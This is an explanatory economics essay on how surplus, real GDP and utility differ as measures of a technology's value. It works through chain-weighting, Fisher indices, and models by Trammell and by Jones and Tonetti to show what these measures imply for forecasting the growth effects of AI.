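# Surplus, Output or Utility: How to Measure the Economic Value of a Technology When Forecasting the Impact of AI

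## What surplus, output and utility each count

Economists measure the value of a technology in three main ways. Surplus is the amount people would pay for what the technology provides, minus what it costs. Real output is the quantity of goods and services an economy produces, with each good weighted by its price or its share of spending. Utility is a number representing how well off a person is by their own preferences. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use all three, often calling each one "value", although the same technical advance can look several times larger on one measure than on another.

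A hypothetical market shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose 100,000 people each want an AI service to translate one letter, and the most they would pay is spread evenly from almost nothing to almost $100. Competition keeps the price equal to the cost of providing each translation, which is initially $60. Then a better model lowers the price to $10.

### Spending, quantity and surplus

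A demand curve gives the quantity that people will buy at each price. Here it is a straight line, P = 100 − Q, with the price P in dollars and the quantity Q in thousands of translations. Its height at the 40,000th translation, $60, is the most that the 40,000th-keenest person would pay. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2024), which uses these concepts to judge regulations, calls that height marginal willingness to pay. Adding up the heights for everyone who buys gives total willingness to pay, which is the area under the curve up to the quantity sold, or 100Q − Q²/2.

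Suppose 40,000 people buy at $60. They spend $2.4 million in total but would have paid $3.2 million. The $0.8 million difference is their consumer surplus, which is willingness to pay minus the price paid, summed over buyers. These figures are quite different at a price of $10.

| | Price $60 | Price $10 | New figure ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $2.4m | $0.9m | 0.375 |
| Quantity | 40,000 | 90,000 | 2.25 |
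| Total willingness to pay | $3.2m | $4.95m | 1.55 |
| Consumer surplus | $0.8m | $4.05m | 5.06 |

An analyst who tracked the industry's revenue would conclude that translation had shrunk by more than half, even though the number of letters translated more than doubled. Total willingness to pay rose more slowly than quantity because the new customers valued a translation less than the existing ones did, and none of them would have paid more than $60. Much of the fivefold rise in surplus is due to its low starting point, so the dollar gain of $3.25 million is the safer figure to use. Of that gain, $2.0 million is a saving of $50 each for the 40,000 people who were already buying, and the other $1.25 million goes to the 50,000 new customers.

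Sellers gain nothing in this market, since price equals cost. EPA defines producer surplus, the sellers' gain, as the area below the price and above the marginal cost curve, which gives the cost of making each additional unit. Social surplus is consumer surplus plus producer surplus, corrected for effects on third parties. Suppose that one firm owned the better model and kept charging $60 after its costs had fallen to $10. Consumer surplus would stay at $0.8 million and the firm would make $2.0 million, so social surplus would rise from $0.8 million to $2.8 million with no more translations produced. The gain would come entirely from labour and equipment freed for other work. Social surplus would still be $1.25 million below the competitive result, because 50,000 people would go without a translation that costs less to produce than they would pay for it. If each translation caused $5 of harm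 to third parties through pollution from power stations, social surplus at the competitive price of $10 would be $3.6 million instead of $4.05 million.

Economists developed these sums for benefit-cost analysis, in which an agency adds up what everyone affected by a policy would pay for its effects and subtracts the costs. A dollar gained or lost counts the same no matter who gains or loses it. A policy passes the underlying standard, the Kaldor-Hicks test, if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do.

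### Output

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP). The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)* defines it as the value of the final goods and services produced within the country. "Final" excludes whatever firms use up in making something else. A translation sold to a household therefore counts directly, while one sold to a law firm enters GDP only through the price of the firm's own services.

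Nominal GDP values output at the prices of the year in which people produce it, so the translation market contributes $2.4 million before the price cut and $0.9 million after it. The economy as a whole need not shrink, because buyers now have $1.5 million to spend on other things, and the labour and equipment that used to go into translation can supply them. Real GDP is an index of quantity, meant to strip out changes in price. For translation alone it is easy to calculate, and rises 2.25 times whichever year's prices are used. Adding translations to haircuts and houses is harder because the weight given to translations depends on the year's prices. The extra 50,000 translations are worth $3.0 million at the old price and $0.5 million at the new one. Statistical agencies reduce this problem by chain-weighting, which updates the weights period by period.

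Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs combined. It is the A in Q = A × F(L, K), where Q is output, L is labour, K is capital and F is the production function. Hulten and Nakamura (2022), in *Is GDP Becoming Obsolete?*, point out that one can also measure productivity growth from prices, since a more productive industry sells its output for less relative to what it pays for inputs. If the cost of a translation falls from $60 to $10 while wages and the cost of capital stay the same, each translation must use a sixth of the inputs it used before. Productivity in translation has therefore risen sixfold, while output has risen 2.25 times and revenue has fallen.

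GDP excludes some things however useful they are. If a daughter translates a letter for her parents at home, GDP does not change, but if they buy the same translation from an AI company, it rises. The United Nations' *Introduction* to the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for these statistics, gives two practical reasons for excluding unpaid housework. Including large sums that never pass through a market would obscure what is happening in markets. Counting housework as production would also make everyone who does any self-employed, so by definition almost no one could be unemployed.

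If the price of a translation falls from $10 to zero and another business covers the cost, all 100,000 people use the service and consumer surplus reaches its maximum of $5.0 million. Spending on translation, and therefore its direct contribution to nominal GDP, falls to zero. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek identify free digital goods and quality improvements in personalised services as effects of AI that GDP misses. The amounts may already be large. Survey estimates in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* put the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier.

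None of this would have surprised the people who designed the accounts. As Hulten and Nakamura recount, the United States entered the Great Depression with no official estimates of total output, and by 1933 a quarter of the workforce was unemployed. The government needed figures to guide its response, and GDP is still best suited to managing downturns and allocating resources. Simon Kuznets, who led the early American work, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred" from its national income (quoted by the International Panel on Social Progress, IPSP 2026). The United Nations still warns of this in its guidance, and concedes that governments and the public routinely ignore the warning.

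### Utility

Spread evenly over all 100,000 people, the $3.25 million gain in surplus comes to $32.50 each, though the actual gains range from nothing, for those who still do not buy, to $50. Economists usually assume that marginal utility, the extra utility from one more dollar of spending, falls as people get richer. A common way to express this is to set utility equal to the natural logarithm of yearly spending, so that equal percentage increases in spending bring equal gains in utility. For someone who lives on $50,000 a year, $32.50 is an increase of 0.065 percent and raises utility by 0.00065. For someone who lives on $5,000, it is an increase of 0.65 percent and raises utility by 0.0065, ten times as much. The same $3.25 million gain in surplus therefore adds about 65 units of utility if all 100,000 people live on $50,000, and about 648 if they all live on $5,000.

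Income also shapes the demand curve. If utility is logarithmic, giving up $80 out of $50,000 lowers a person's utility by exactly as much as giving up $8 out of $5,000. Two people to whom a translation matters equally may therefore be willing to pay $80 and $8. If the price falls from $60 to $10, the richer person saves $50, while the poorer person still does not buy and so contributes nothing to consumer surplus before or after the price cut.

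The factor of ten comes from the logarithm, and shoppers' behaviour cannot confirm it. To explain what people buy, economists need only ordinal utility, which only ranks outcomes from worse to better. Comparing the sizes of gains requires cardinal utility, in which the differences between the numbers also have meaning, and comparing gains between people requires the further assumption that one person's unit of utility equals another's. If utility were the square root of spending instead of the logarithm, the poorer person's gain would be about 3.2 times the richer person's, and if it were proportional to spending, the two gains would be equal. All of these formulas imply the same purchases of translations, because under each one a person prefers more money to less.

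An economist who treats a sum of surpluses as a sum of welfare also tacitly assumes proportional utility. EPA acknowledges that consumer surplus is an exact monetary measure of even one person's gain only if the marginal utility of income is constant, an assumption it describes as "almost never true in reality". The error is trivial for a $10 translation, but would not be for a technology that was as good for its users as doubling their spending. With logarithmic utility, someone who spends $5,000 a year would pay at most $2,500 a year to get such a technology, but once they had it, they would want at least $5,000 a year to give it up. These are both correct figures, the first for willingness to pay and the second for willingness to accept (the least a person would take to part with something), yet they differ by a factor of two.

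Utility is the measure designed for comparing welfare, between people or between whole states of the world. Such comparisons need ethical judgements that many economists prefer to leave to others. Disagreement over these judgements affects policy. When a 2023 draft of the US government's guidance on benefit-cost analysis proposed weighting gains by the recipients' income, Viscusi, an economist on the review panel, called the weights the draft's most problematic component.

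### Why a forecaster has to choose

Someone evaluating a policy can report surplus, output and an estimate of utility side by side, but a forecaster has to decide in advance what would make the forecast correct. Transformative AI is usually described as AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and most attempts to make that precise use output. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, mention a threshold of 30 percent yearly growth in real output, even though they hold that the final objective is social welfare, including health and a sense of meaning. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they have also defined it by growth in total factor productivity at three to five times the historical rate or more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a definition based on capability, under which machines must do every economically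 valuable task better than people, and growth is a consequence that may come later.

Current figures are far below the growth thresholds. Syverson (2026) considers the recent rise in American productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year, which began while AI investment was still small relative to the economy, so AI's part in it is uncertain. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has GDP growing by 15 percent a year by 2030 in the most extreme of its three scenarios. It assigns no value to AI's use in household production, most of which lies outside GDP. A family that got free tutoring and help with its legal letters could gain a great deal in any of those scenarios without adding to measured growth. Conversely, GDP includes investment in the year it takes place, so a rush to build data centres raises growth immediately, whatever the buildings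 turn out to be worth. Two forecasters could correctly predict the number of tutoring sessions and data centres and still disagree about whether transformative AI had arrived.

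## How to calculate real output, and what the price weights do

A forecast that GDP will grow by 30 percent a year does not specify how statisticians will add up the things the economy makes. When a technology makes one good much cheaper than everything else, the choice of which year's prices to use as weights can make measured growth several times higher or lower. The choice would not matter if all prices rose or fell by the same proportion.

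### Apples and brass

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagined an economy that makes only apples and brass. In year 0, people consume 3 units of each, at $1 a unit. Someone then discovers a better way to make brass. In year 1, brass costs $0.10 a unit and people consume 15 units of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same.

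| | Output in year 0 | Output in year 1 | Year 1 ÷ year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year's own prices (nominal) | $6.00 | $4.50 | 0.75 |
| Year 0 prices | $6.00 | $18.00 | 3.00 |
| Year 1 prices | $3.30 | $4.50 | 1.36 |
| Fisher index | | | 2.02 |

Economists call the calculation at old prices a Laspeyres index and the one at new prices a Paasche index. The 12 extra units of brass raise output by $12.00 from $6.00 at the old prices, but by only $1.20 from $3.30 at the new ones. The old price is too high for the extra units, because people stopped at 3 when brass cost $1 and so would not have paid $1 for any more. The new price is too low for nearly all of them, since someone would have paid almost $1 for the fourth. Likewise, buyers of the 50,000 extra translations in the earlier example would have paid $1.75 million for them, which lies between their values at the old and new prices.

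The economist Irving Fisher's compromise was the geometric mean of the two answers, √(3.00 × 1.36) = 2.02. The same formula applied to prices gives 0.37, so prices fell by 63 percent on average, and 2.02 × 0.37 = 0.75, which is the change in nominal output. Landefeld and Parker, in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, count this property among the advantages of the Fisher index. Wentworth was therefore too quick to warn that real GDP is not nominal GDP divided by inflation, since dividing by the matching price index gives exactly 2.02. Statisticians mostly calculate real output by division too, and few of them count physical units. They divide spending on each type of good by a price index for that type (its deflator), then combine the results.

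Whether 2.02 is the right answer depends on people's preferences. Suppose their elasticity of substitution (how readily they switch between goods when relative prices change) is the same at every price. It must then be about 0.7, because consumption of brass relative to apples rose fivefold when the relative price of brass fell tenfold (log 5 ÷ log 10). People with those preferences would find the year 1 basket just as good as 5.85 units of each good, which is 1.95 times what they had in year 0. For them, the Fisher index is about 4 percent too high, growth at old prices is 54 percent too high, and growth at new prices is 30 percent too low.

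### Why the United States moved to chain-weighting

From about the Second World War until 1996, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. This method is simple, and it makes real consumption, investment, government spending and net exports sum exactly to real GDP. It became hard to defend as computer prices fell. Steindel's *Chain-weighting* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, December 1995) reports that the price index for office and computing equipment fell an average of 11.0 percent a year from 1985 to 1995, while real spending on it grew 20.9 percent a year. At 1987 prices, a computer made in 1995 counted for far more in real output than buyers paid for it.

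Steindel describes a factory that makes widgets. In 1987 a computer costs more than a widget, but by 1995 the two sell for the same price and take the same materials and labour to make. If the owner turns a knob in 1995 to switch the factory from widgets to computers, nothing of economic importance changes, but real GDP at 1987 prices goes up.

Another of Steindel's examples is an economy that makes potato chips and computers. Output of potato chips rises slowly, from 10,000 bags in 1977 to 13,000 in 1992, and their price rises from $2.00 to $3.50 a bag. Every five years, the output of computers doubles and their price halves, so over the same period output rises from 1 to 8 and the price falls from $10,000 to $1,250.

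| Real growth (percent) | 1977–82 | 1982–87 | 1987–92 | 1977–92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 1977 prices | 40.0 | 52.4 | 65.6 | 253.3 |
| At 1992 prices | 13.1 | 14.6 | 18.1 | 53.1 |
| Chained | 32.5 | 27.2 | 23.3 | 107.8 |

The totals differ widely, but the difference in trends should worry a forecaster more. Computers improve at the same steady pace throughout. With fixed prices from either end of the period, growth speeds up because the fastest-growing good makes up a rising share of the total. With chaining, growth slows because computers fall from a third of spending to 18 percent. A forecaster would expect explosive growth after extrapolating the first row and stagnation after extrapolating the last, even though both rows describe the same technology.

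BEA moved its base year from 1972 to 1982 and then to 1987, and each move changed its estimates of past growth. The change from 1982 to 1987 prices lowered average growth for 1982–88 by 0.3 percentage points a year. Landefeld and Parker call the underlying problem substitution bias. People buy more of what becomes relatively cheap, so output tends to grow fastest for goods whose prices fall. Fixed weights therefore usually understate growth before the base year and overstate it afterwards.

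Chain-weighting avoids using a distant base year. BEA compares each year only with the year before, using a Fisher index based on both years' prices, and multiplies the yearly growth factors together. *The measurement of output prices and productivity* (2018), a Brookings Institution paper, notes in its glossary that other formulas can be chained in the same way. Chaining affects measured growth, as does the choice of formula. In the potato-chip economy, a single Fisher comparison of 1977 with 1992 gives growth of 133 percent, while Steindel's chained measure, which takes a simple average in each five-year step, gives about 108 percent.

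With chaining, BEA no longer has to revise old growth rates whenever it picks a new reference year, and switching between equally expensive products no longer adds to measured growth. Economists still like to see real GDP in dollars, so BEA takes nominal GDP in a reference year and extends it backwards and forwards at the chained growth rates. The components of the resulting series don't add up to the total, and far from the reference year the discrepancy can be large. In chained 1992 dollars, business equipment seems to account for 6.2 percent of growth in the 1954–57 expansion, and 8.4 percent of growth belongs to no component. When Landefeld and Parker repeated the calculation with a reference period inside the expansion, equipment accounted for 10.1 percent and the unexplained part almost vanished. Estimates of how much data centres or software have added to growth need the same care,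 because simply dividing one chained-dollar series by another can mislead.

### Does real GDP track the goods that changed least?

Wentworth came to the subject because he was puzzled that US real GDP had grown only about sixfold since 1960. He had a laptop, a smartphone, noise-cancelling earbuds, streaming music and an internet connection on his desk. He guessed that any one of these would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's yearly income in 1960, if anyone could have made it at all. By that reasoning, real GDP should have grown by a factor of hundreds.

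Wentworth's explanation was that official statistics use recent prices. By his deliberately rough estimate, the cost of a transistor has fallen by a factor of a trillion since 1960. At 1960 prices, the transistors on one modern chip would be worth billions of dollars. At today's prices, all the transistors in the world in 1960 would be worth almost nothing, and the output of 1960 consists mainly of things that are still expensive, such as housing. He concluded that "real GDP growth mostly tracks production of goods which aren't revolutionized", meaning goods whose production costs haven't fallen greatly. He was asking whether decades of smooth GDP growth give any reason to expect smooth progress in AI.

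The desk calculation is wrong because it multiplies today's quantities by prices that could only have applied to the first few units. A rich businessman in 1960 might have given a hundred houses for a smartphone, but the whole country could not have paid a hundred times its total income for a few hundred million of them. Wentworth accepted this objection when other readers raised it, and added a note that GDP at 1960 prices would not measure gains in utility either. He still recommended old prices for judging how strange the future would look to someone alive today.

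The claim about unrevolutionised goods is harder to assess. It fails in Wentworth's own economy if read as a statement about where growth comes from. Output of apples does not change, so brass accounts for all of the growth, even at the new prices, which only make that growth small. The claim also rests on fixed recent prices, which BEA had abandoned 25 years earlier. Wentworth knew this, but he tried chaining and judged that over long periods it led to much the same conclusion, because a booming sector lifts growth for a few years until its falling prices reduce its weight. He also thought that most other countries still used fixed prices as standard, but a reader pointed out that nearly all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted chaining.

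In the comments below the post, Ege Erdil objected that the weights are there for a reason. Suppose a person consumes quantities c₁, c₂ and so on, at prices p₁, p₂ and so on. Write U₁ for the marginal utility of one more unit of good 1. A small change in consumption changes utility by

dU = U₁dc₁ + U₂dc₂ + …

Someone who spends their money as well as possible gets the same extra utility, λ, from the last dollar spent on each good, because otherwise they could gain by moving a dollar from one good to another. So U₁ = λp₁, U₂ = λp₂ and so on, which gives

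dU = λ(p₁dc₁ + p₂dc₂ + …) = λ × total spending × real growth.

The sum in brackets is the change in consumption, valued at current prices. Dividing it by total spending gives real growth, which equals the average growth rate of all goods, weighted by their shares of spending. Over a period short enough for λ to stay roughly constant, real growth therefore weights each change by what it is worth to the consumer. A good that has become so cheap that it hardly counts towards real growth is one that people hardly care about having a little more of.

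Over longer periods λ changes, and we cannot tell by how much from prices alone. Erdil pointed out that this problem does not arise with Cobb-Douglas preferences, under which people spend a constant fraction of their budget on each good whatever its price. With two goods, U = c₁ᵃ × c₂¹⁻ᵃ, where a is the fraction spent on good 1. The growth rate of U is then a times the growth rate of c₁ plus (1 − a) times the growth rate of c₂. Chained real output also weights the growth of each good by its spending share, so it grows by the same factor as U over any period.

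*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) shows that the result holds whenever everyone has the same homothetic preferences, meaning that richer and poorer people divide their budgets among goods in the same proportions. This is more general than the Cobb-Douglas case, which Erdil suspected was the only one that would work. With homothetic preferences, we can choose a U that doubles whenever all quantities double. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions then implies that U₁c₁ + U₂c₂ + … = U, so λ times total spending equals U, and the equation above becomes dU/U = real growth. If real output doubles, people are therefore as well off as if they had twice as much of everything. They are not necessarily twice as happy, because U only ranks baskets of goods.

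These conditions never hold exactly. Trammell's counterexample is that Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. When the conditions fail, the total can depend on the order in which goods improved, and new goods can lower growth while making people better off. The conditions also don't cover what happens between one measurement and the next, which is why statisticians need an index formula.

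Erdil also questioned whether cost is a sensible way to identify a revolution. His example was wine of the 2058 vintage, which nobody can make today at any price but which will cost a few dollars in 2058. No one would call 2058 a revolutionary year for that reason. Wentworth replied that what matters is how much buyers would pay, and that a crate of 2058 wine would fetch a finite sum at auction. Erdil's next example avoids this difficulty, because people already land spacecraft on Mars. The cost of doing so could fall by a factor of a billion without consumers gaining anything comparable.

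Wentworth answered that he was not using GDP as a stand-in for consumers' welfare. He meant that the GDP curve looks much the same whether or not a revolution has taken place, so no one can tell from the curve whether one has. Erdil asked for a model in which that was true. The answer depends on how people's spending changes when something becomes very cheap, and a worked example can settle most of it.

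### A good that becomes a thousand times cheaper

Suppose a good takes 5 percent of everyone's spending and its price falls by a factor of 1,000. Money incomes and all other prices stay the same. To find the true gain, divide income by a cost-of-living index, which the Brookings paper defines as the change in the cost of reaching a fixed level of utility. If the elasticity of substitution between this good and everything else is a constant σ, real income rises by a factor of

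(0.05 × 1,000^(σ−1) + 0.95)^(1/(σ−1)).

When σ is 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), this becomes 1,000^0.05. The table compares the true gain with the gain each index would give, all expressed as new real income divided by old. In the chained version, the price falls in ten equal steps, roughly halving each time.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True real income | 1.10 | 1.41 | 51 |
| Index at old prices | 2.66 | 51 | 981 |
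| Index at new prices | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Fisher index, one step | 1.67 | 7.3 | 32 |
| Fisher index, chained over ten steps | 1.11 | 1.45 | 51 |
| The good's final share of spending | 0.17% | 5% | 98% |

Wentworth is entirely right about an index at fixed recent prices. It shows growth of 5 percent in every column, because the original basket costs about 95 percent of people's income at the new prices, and the index compares that cost with their whole income, however they spend the rest. A reader could not tell from this index whether people had gained a modest convenience or a fifty-fold rise in living standards.

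Chaining changes the result. With an elasticity of 2, spending shifts towards the good that became cheap until that good accounts for almost all growth in real GDP. With an elasticity of 1, the good permanently keeps its 5 percent weight, and its fall in price raises real GDP by 41 percent. If the fall took 20 years, it would add a noticeable 1.7 percentage points to growth each year.

Wentworth's claim holds for BEA's actual method only when the elasticity is below 1. At 0.5, a thousandfold fall in price raises real income by 10.4 percent, a millionfold fall raises it by 10.8 percent, and making the good free would add almost nothing more. Past a certain point, you can't tell from real GDP how much better the technology has become. This is the model Erdil asked for, but the 10 percent still accurately measures what people gained, because they had been spending only 5 percent of their income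 on the good and soon had about as much of it as they could use.

The table supports Erdil's interpretation of the weights. The chained index comes within about 3 percent of the true gain in all three columns, including those where preferences are not Cobb-Douglas. But this accuracy depends on measuring often. A statistician who compared only the start and the end would report growth of 67 percent instead of 10 percent in the first column, and more than sevenfold growth instead of 41 percent in the second. The accuracy also depends on everyone having the same homothetic preferences, which the table assumes but which is not true of real people.

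Neither side's argument shows that real GDP measures technological progress. Cost falls a thousandfold in all three columns, but real income rises by anywhere from a tenth to a factor of 51. Wentworth's claim that transistors vanish from the statistics and Erdil's claim that GDP weighs every advance correctly can both be true of the same index.

An elasticity of 2 is unlikely to last through a thousandfold fall in price, because people would have to cut their consumption of everything else, including food and housing, by 98 percent. Over a narrower range, spending can rise as prices fall. Steindel's figures for office and computing equipment from 1985 to 1995 imply that spending in current dollars rose by about 7.6 percent a year while prices fell by 11 percent a year, the opposite of what happened to brass. Some of that increase must have come from a growing economy and new uses for computers,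 so the figures don't give the elasticity directly, but they do show that a rapidly improving technology can keep its weight in GDP for a time. To predict how cheaper AI will affect measured growth, a forecaster needs to estimate both how quickly the price will fall and what share of spending AI will take at each price.

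## How output growth can slow while technology speeds up

Chained GDP did well in the last example partly because everyone in it had the same homothetic preferences. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that without this assumption there is no definite quantity for GDP to measure. GDP growth can then slow because technology has improved, and better data will not fix this.

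In his view, many familiar complaints about GDP are only about measurement. Statisticians could ask people what free apps are worth to them, put a price on home cooking and good weather, and record every price continuously. If everyone shared homothetic preferences, these fixes would make GDP a perfect measure of prosperity. With real preferences, even perfect records would give totals that depend on the order in which a country acquires goods, so two countries that start and finish with identical goods could differ in measured growth. Economists have understood this since the 1970s, but Trammell and Jones (2026) complain in *When GDP Misleads* that most ignore it. They propose inferring living standards from the value of a statistical life instead.

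Going back to fixed prices would remove the path dependence, since the value of a basket at fixed prices depends only on what is in it. But it would introduce an extreme version of substitution bias. Trammell points out that if the oceans turned into orange juice, output at today's prices would rise enormously, even though the only real change would be free orange juice for people near a beach.

### Food and string quartets

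Trammell's simplest economy produces only food, and output grows 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. After an initial burst, the supply of quartets grows 1 percent a year. There is an upper limit to the utility a person can get from either good, because there is only so much pleasure in eating apples or hearing the same performance again. These preferences are not homothetic. When food is cheaper, a poor person buys only food, while a richer person buys both.

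As food becomes abundant, people value additional food less and spend a growing share of their money on quartets. Real growth is 3 percent when quartets take half of spending, and it falls toward 1 percent as their share approaches 100 percent. Yet everyone has as much food as they would have had without the invention, and they also have music.

If the quartets later disappear, real GDP ends up lower, sometimes far lower, than if they had never existed. Suppose c units of either good give a person c/(1 + c) units of utility, one of the formulas Trammell's example allows. The table shows chained real output for this person, calculated continuously so that infrequent measurement causes no error. For simplicity, the supply of quartets stays at 1 once they arrive.

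| | Food | Quartets | Utility | Real output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Quartets arrive | 10 | 1 | 1.41 | 9.9 |
| Food grows a hundredfold | 1,000 | 1 | 1.50 | 13.4 |
| Quartets disappear | 1,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.014 |
| Food grows a hundredfold, no quartets ever | 1,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 |

The last two rows describe the same basket, but real output differs by a factor of about 7,000. Someone with 10 units of food already values music far more than another meal, so the arrival of quartets raises output tenfold. By the time the quartets disappear, extra food is worth almost nothing, so losing them cuts output by a factor of nearly 1,000. Even while the quartets last, the person who has them has less than a seventh of the real output of the person who never did, despite being better off.

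Trammell argues that GDP has been so useful despite this problem because we usually use it to compare countries at one time, or years within one country's history. He imagines a series of inventions in which the first good grows at 5 percent a year, the second at 5/2 percent, the third at 5/3 percent and so on. If people invent n goods, long-run growth falls to 5/n percent. In this world, countries with higher GDP are still richer, boom years are still better than slumps, and later centuries are still better than earlier ones. But AI forecasters have to compare possible futures, and here the futures with more inventions are better to live in and have slower growth.

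Output of new goods doesn't always grow slowly. Output of semiconductors has grown much faster than output of musical performances, and a new good whose output grows faster than average raises GDP growth. Trammell gives two reasons why new goods might still often slow GDP growth. First, researchers have to divide their effort among more products. Second, where firms learn by producing, a new product made in small numbers may improve more slowly than one already in mass production.

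### Full automation with a new good

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), Trammell applied the idea to AI. In his model, a person's utility is ln c₁ + c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the quantities consumed of two goods. At first only good 1 exists. Its output grows 2 percent a year, so GDP does too.

When output of good 1 reaches one unit per person, a technical advance fully automates its production and makes good 2 possible. For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods grows 30 percent a year, continuously compounded, and the two goods cost the same per unit. People keep buying one unit each of good 1, because a second would be worth less than another unit of good 2. All the extra capacity goes into good 2, and GDP grows 30 percent a year until it is about 67 times as large.

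Productivity in good 2 then stops improving, while productivity growth in good 1 rises to 100 percent a year. Output of good 1 more than doubles every year, but with logarithmic utility, the value of another unit falls as fast as the quantity rises, so good 1 stays at 1/67 of spending. GDP growth is therefore 100/67 percent, or about 1.5 percent, a year, slower than before automation. If no one had invented good 2, growth would have risen from 2 to 30 to 100 percent a year, but everyone would have been much worse off.

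Good 2 first appears at a price so high that no one wants any, so the usual complaint about new goods, that statisticians miss the surplus on the first units people buy, does not apply here.

The physicist Jess Riedel objected in the comments that neither automation nor invention causes the slowdown. Suppose good 2 had always been available, with productivity growing more slowly than for good 1. With the same utility function, people would at first buy only good 1. Once they had enough of it, they would turn to good 2, and GDP growth would fall towards good 2's slower rate without any change in technology. Riedel concludes that the slowdown comes from what people want. We have already learned a good deal about that from past growth, and there is little reason to expect AI to uncover stranger wants than earlier technologies did. Slow growth after full automation would imply "something pretty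 weird about human utility".

Trammell accepted much of this. He replied that if AI only moved the economy faster along its existing path, the past would be a good guide and GDP growth would rise a lot. It would then be a coincidence if people lost interest in the fast-growing goods just as automation arrived. But the advances that make full automation possible should also change which products people can make, so the timing need not be a coincidence. The change also doesn't have to come soon. At 30 percent annual growth, an economy becomes several orders of magnitude larger within a few decades, and no one knows what people that rich would want more of. Trammell still said he would be surprised if this effect alone outweighed the direct boost from automation, and he thought the effect could equally well add to that boost.

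### Every good becomes free and growth stays the same

Riedel also suspected that such results arise only if goods differ drastically, either in how quickly people tire of them or in how their productivity grows. Trammell answered with an example in which all goods are alike except for their dates.

The goods are numbered continuously from 0 upwards, and good n becomes free in year n. Until then its price is i, the number of years left. A person gets 1 − e^(−x) units of utility from x units of any good, so no good can contribute more than 1 unit. Everyone has a budget of ¼. To maximize utility, they consume the free goods without limit, buy −ln i units of each good that will become free within a year, and buy none of the rest. The table shows one good over the year before it becomes free.

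| Years until free | Units bought | Spending, relative to the average good | Growth in quantity (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 434 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.18 | 2,171 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives 400 percent in every row. As a good nears the date on which it becomes free, its output grows faster and faster, but people spend less and less on it, and the two effects cancel. GDP growth therefore stays at 400 percent a year forever, even though every good in turn becomes infinitely abundant. The figure of 400 depends on the units chosen, and only its constancy matters. Trammell compares the model to books. Anyone can open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like for free, but readers now spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

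He suspects that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. Horii (2024), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, reached a related result with a model in which a constant number of new goods appears each year. In this model, measured GDP can grow steadily without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of what people consume.

The example answers Riedel's suspicion, but it doesn't show that GDP would miss an acceleration. If goods became free at twice the pace, GDP growth would double to 800 percent. Growth is constant in the example because new goods arrive and become cheaper at a constant pace. In this model, AI would leave measured growth unchanged only if it made existing goods cheaper without making later ones arrive sooner.

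### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

Economists who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth usually appeal to Baumol's cost disease. When productivity rises quickly in some industries and slowly in others, and people don't readily substitute between their products, spending shifts to the slow industries, which lowers average growth. This is how brass lost its weight in Wentworth's economy.

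Trammell's new-goods effect works through the same shift in spending, but Baumol's argument is normally about existing goods that machines can't make. A sceptic can reply to Baumol that we can foresee few such goods, whereas Trammell's slowdown can happen even when machines make everything. If people share the same homothetic preferences, the cost disease limits how much better off they become, and GDP measures this correctly. In Trammell's examples, however, people gain a great deal even as GDP growth slows.

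Non-homothetic preferences can also make chained GDP overstate welfare growth. Baqaee and Burstein found that if rising incomes or changing tastes, rather than relative prices, caused the long-run shift of spending between industries, the cost disease is twice as important for their preferred measure of welfare.

The most detailed recent attempt to put numbers on the bottleneck argument is by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They treat production as a set of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is only 0.3, so every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit total output. Jones and Tonetti call these weak links. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of costs, output would rise by a factor of

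(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so infinitely good software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Cognitive work that someone could do remotely might account for a third of GDP, and automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by about 19 percent. These estimates are sensitive to σ. Automating the same cognitive work would raise output by 50 percent if σ were 0.5 and more than triple it if σ were 0.75.

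These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. In the full model, machines take over more tasks as they improve, including research tasks, which leads to better machines. Jones and Tonetti consider two rates of machine improvement. They base the first on American private business since 1950, where they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. For the second, they assume that all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year.

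With the private-business figures, growth is still below 3 percent a year in 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether people remain essential for 3 percent of tasks or for none makes almost no difference before the end of the century. Later, growth explodes if machines can do everything, but if some tasks always need people, it eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. With the computer-industry figures, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

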